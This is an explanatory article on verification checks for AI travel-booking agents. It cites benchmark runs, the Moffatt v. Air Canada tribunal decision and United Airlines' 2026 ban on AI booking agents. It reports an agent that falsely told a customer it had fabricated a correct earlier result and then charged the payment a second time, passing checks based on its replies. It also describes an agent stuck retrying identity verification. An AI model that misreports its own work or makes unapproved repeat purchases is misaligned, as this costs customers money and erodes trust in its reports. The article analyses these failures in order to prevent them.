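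Another run shows why the provenance record matters after payment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly processed a $15.50 purchase and reported the customer's 155 earned loyalty points. The customer then pressed for timestamps and reference numbers that the tools hadn't returned. The agent wrongly told the customer that it had made up its earlier result, and later ran the payment again. The run passed the benchmark's checks of the agent's actions, their order and its reply. The error showed up only in the final data, where the account held 310 points instead of 155.

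A travel-planning agent could buy a couple's tickets twice when they approved only one purchase. If the program checks its record of payments before making each one, it can block the second purchase because the couple's approval has already been used.

Grading only the agents' replies would have raised the scores of four leading systems by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. This suggests that checking the record of calls and results catches many errors that a reader of the conversation would miss. The true figure is uncertain because 153 of the 555 tasks set no requirement for the reply and passed the reply check automatically.

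An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed an average of 85.5% of tasks across three rounds of testing, but only 78.2% of tasks in all three. The program should therefore check every trip, including routes that the agent has booked correctly before.

### What the checks cost

For the couple's trip, the costs are roughly as follows:

| Check | Extra time | Extra supplier requests |
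|---|---|---|
| Storing and matching | Very little for names and prices, more if a model has to read a page | None |
| Dates, units and totals | Very little | None |
| Re-pricing | As long as the slower supplier takes to answer | Two: one for the flights and one for the room |
| Showing uncertainty | The couple's reading time | None |
| Consent | As long as the couple take to decide | None, or two if both offers expire |

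Re-pricing only the chosen options takes two to four requests, which is very few compared with the thousands of searches behind an average ticket. More are needed if re-pricing leads to a new choice, or if the developer re-prices every option.

Asking a second model to read a page takes some time and money. In CRM-Agent-Bench, whole tasks averaged 6 to 85 seconds of model time and cost about 3 cents each with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 34 cents with Claude Opus 5. Reading a single page should normally cost less.

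In tests by Hao and colleagues, a solver took an average of 38 seconds per request, and 1.3% of requests reached the 30-minute limit. On a real trip, collecting the options could take longer than solving. TravelPlanner supplied them from a fixed database, but a live agent would have to search for every flight and hotel for the solver to consider.

An agent can also get stuck repeating a check. Banerjee and colleagues describe an earlier run in which Grok 4.6 tried to verify a customer's identity 18 times with a wrong PIN, until the ten-minute limit ended the task. It had already found the order status the customer wanted. Each check therefore needs a retry limit, after which the agent should tell the traveller what it couldn't confirm.

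### Is a warning enough?

A company could skip these checks and tell travellers to "verify important details". This takes almost no effort, but the couple wouldn't know which details are doubtful. Of the five planted errors, they would probably notice only the new fare, and only if they paid on the airline's own page. To find the others, they would have to do much of the agent's work themselves, comparing the hotel dates with the landing time, looking up the baggage rules, reading the linked page and realising that a forecast for Lisbon doesn't cover the paths above Sintra.

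An agent's note is more useful when it is specific. If the agent writes, "The fare was $640 at noon, and I haven't checked it since," the traveller knows what to check and why.

Even a link to the right information may not protect the customer or the company, as the Canadian Civil Resolution Tribunal case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows. Jake Moffatt used the airline's chatbot in November 2022, after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but its answer linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two flights between Vancouver and Toronto and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the refund.

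Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from the chatbot and that Moffatt could have found the correct rule elsewhere on its website. The tribunal rejected both arguments. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. It also found that customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another wasn't, and that the airline hadn't explained why they should have to double-check.

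The legal basis was negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was false or misleading, that it was careless, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The damages appear to be C$10 too low, because the two ticket prices listed in the decision add up to C$1,640.36 and the tribunal used C$1,630.36. A program that added up the prices would have shown the difference.

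The decision leaves several questions open:

- It doesn't settle whether a contract term or a clear disclaimer could protect a company. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but didn't provide the relevant text, so the tribunal found that it hadn't proved this defence.
- It concerned an airline's own chatbot. If an independent agent misstates an airline's rules or books the wrong flight, the agent's developer, the seller and the airline may all dispute who is responsible.
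- The tribunal handles claims of up to $5,000, as Mondaq's *it was my chatbot not me* explains, and courts elsewhere don't have to follow its decisions.
- It is unclear whether the chatbot used AI at all, according to McMillan's *A Word of Caution*, a law firm's commentary. The tribunal's reasoning didn't depend on this, since it treated the chatbot like any other page of the website.

### When the airline refuses the agent

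Even if a plan passes every check and the traveller agrees to it, the airline may not let an AI agent book it. On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned customers from using AI agents to buy or change tickets. *United Bans AI Agents From Booking Flights For Customers* (Vasile, 2026) calls this the first such move by a US airline.

United Airlines' *United Restricts Access for Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) gives three main reasons for the restrictions. Customers who share their passwords with an agent may expose sensitive information. The agent may make unintended purchases, change the account or spend frequent-flyer miles. Automated actions could also break federal rules, such as the requirement that a person confirm at check-in that the bags contain no banned items. The restrictions cover United's website and app, as well as travel agencies and aggregators.

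*United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Bank of America had raised the same concern about passwords a week earlier, warning its customers never to share their login details with agents. This concern applies mainly to agents that log in as the customer, since an agent that books through a travel agency's connection may not need the customer's United password. The example about bags concerns check-in, so it doesn't explain a ban on buying tickets.

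Asking for consent before payment would reduce the risk of unintended purchases, but it doesn't exempt an agent from United's ban. Schlappig (2026), in *United Airlines Bans "AI Agents," Claims It's To "Protect Customers"*, quotes the new contract terms, which count software as an AI agent even if a person supervises or approves its actions, or if it only searches for flights. Schlappig objects that this broad definition could affect tools that help travellers find seats they can buy with miles. The ban mentions buying, changing and servicing, so it is unclear whether searching alone would break it.

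United gives no example of an agent that changed a booking or bought something without permission. The repeated payment in CRM-Agent-Bench shows that an agent can do this, but it happened in a simulation, so it doesn't show how often it happens to real customers.

United refers to "unauthorized" agents in its statement and promises to keep reviewing the policy, so it may approve some agents later. Until then, an agent should find out whether an airline accepts bookings by agents before building a trip around one of its flights. If the couple's best flight is with United, the agent should tell them that they have to buy the tickets themselves, and wait to book the hotel until they have done so, because the fare may change before they reach the checkout page.
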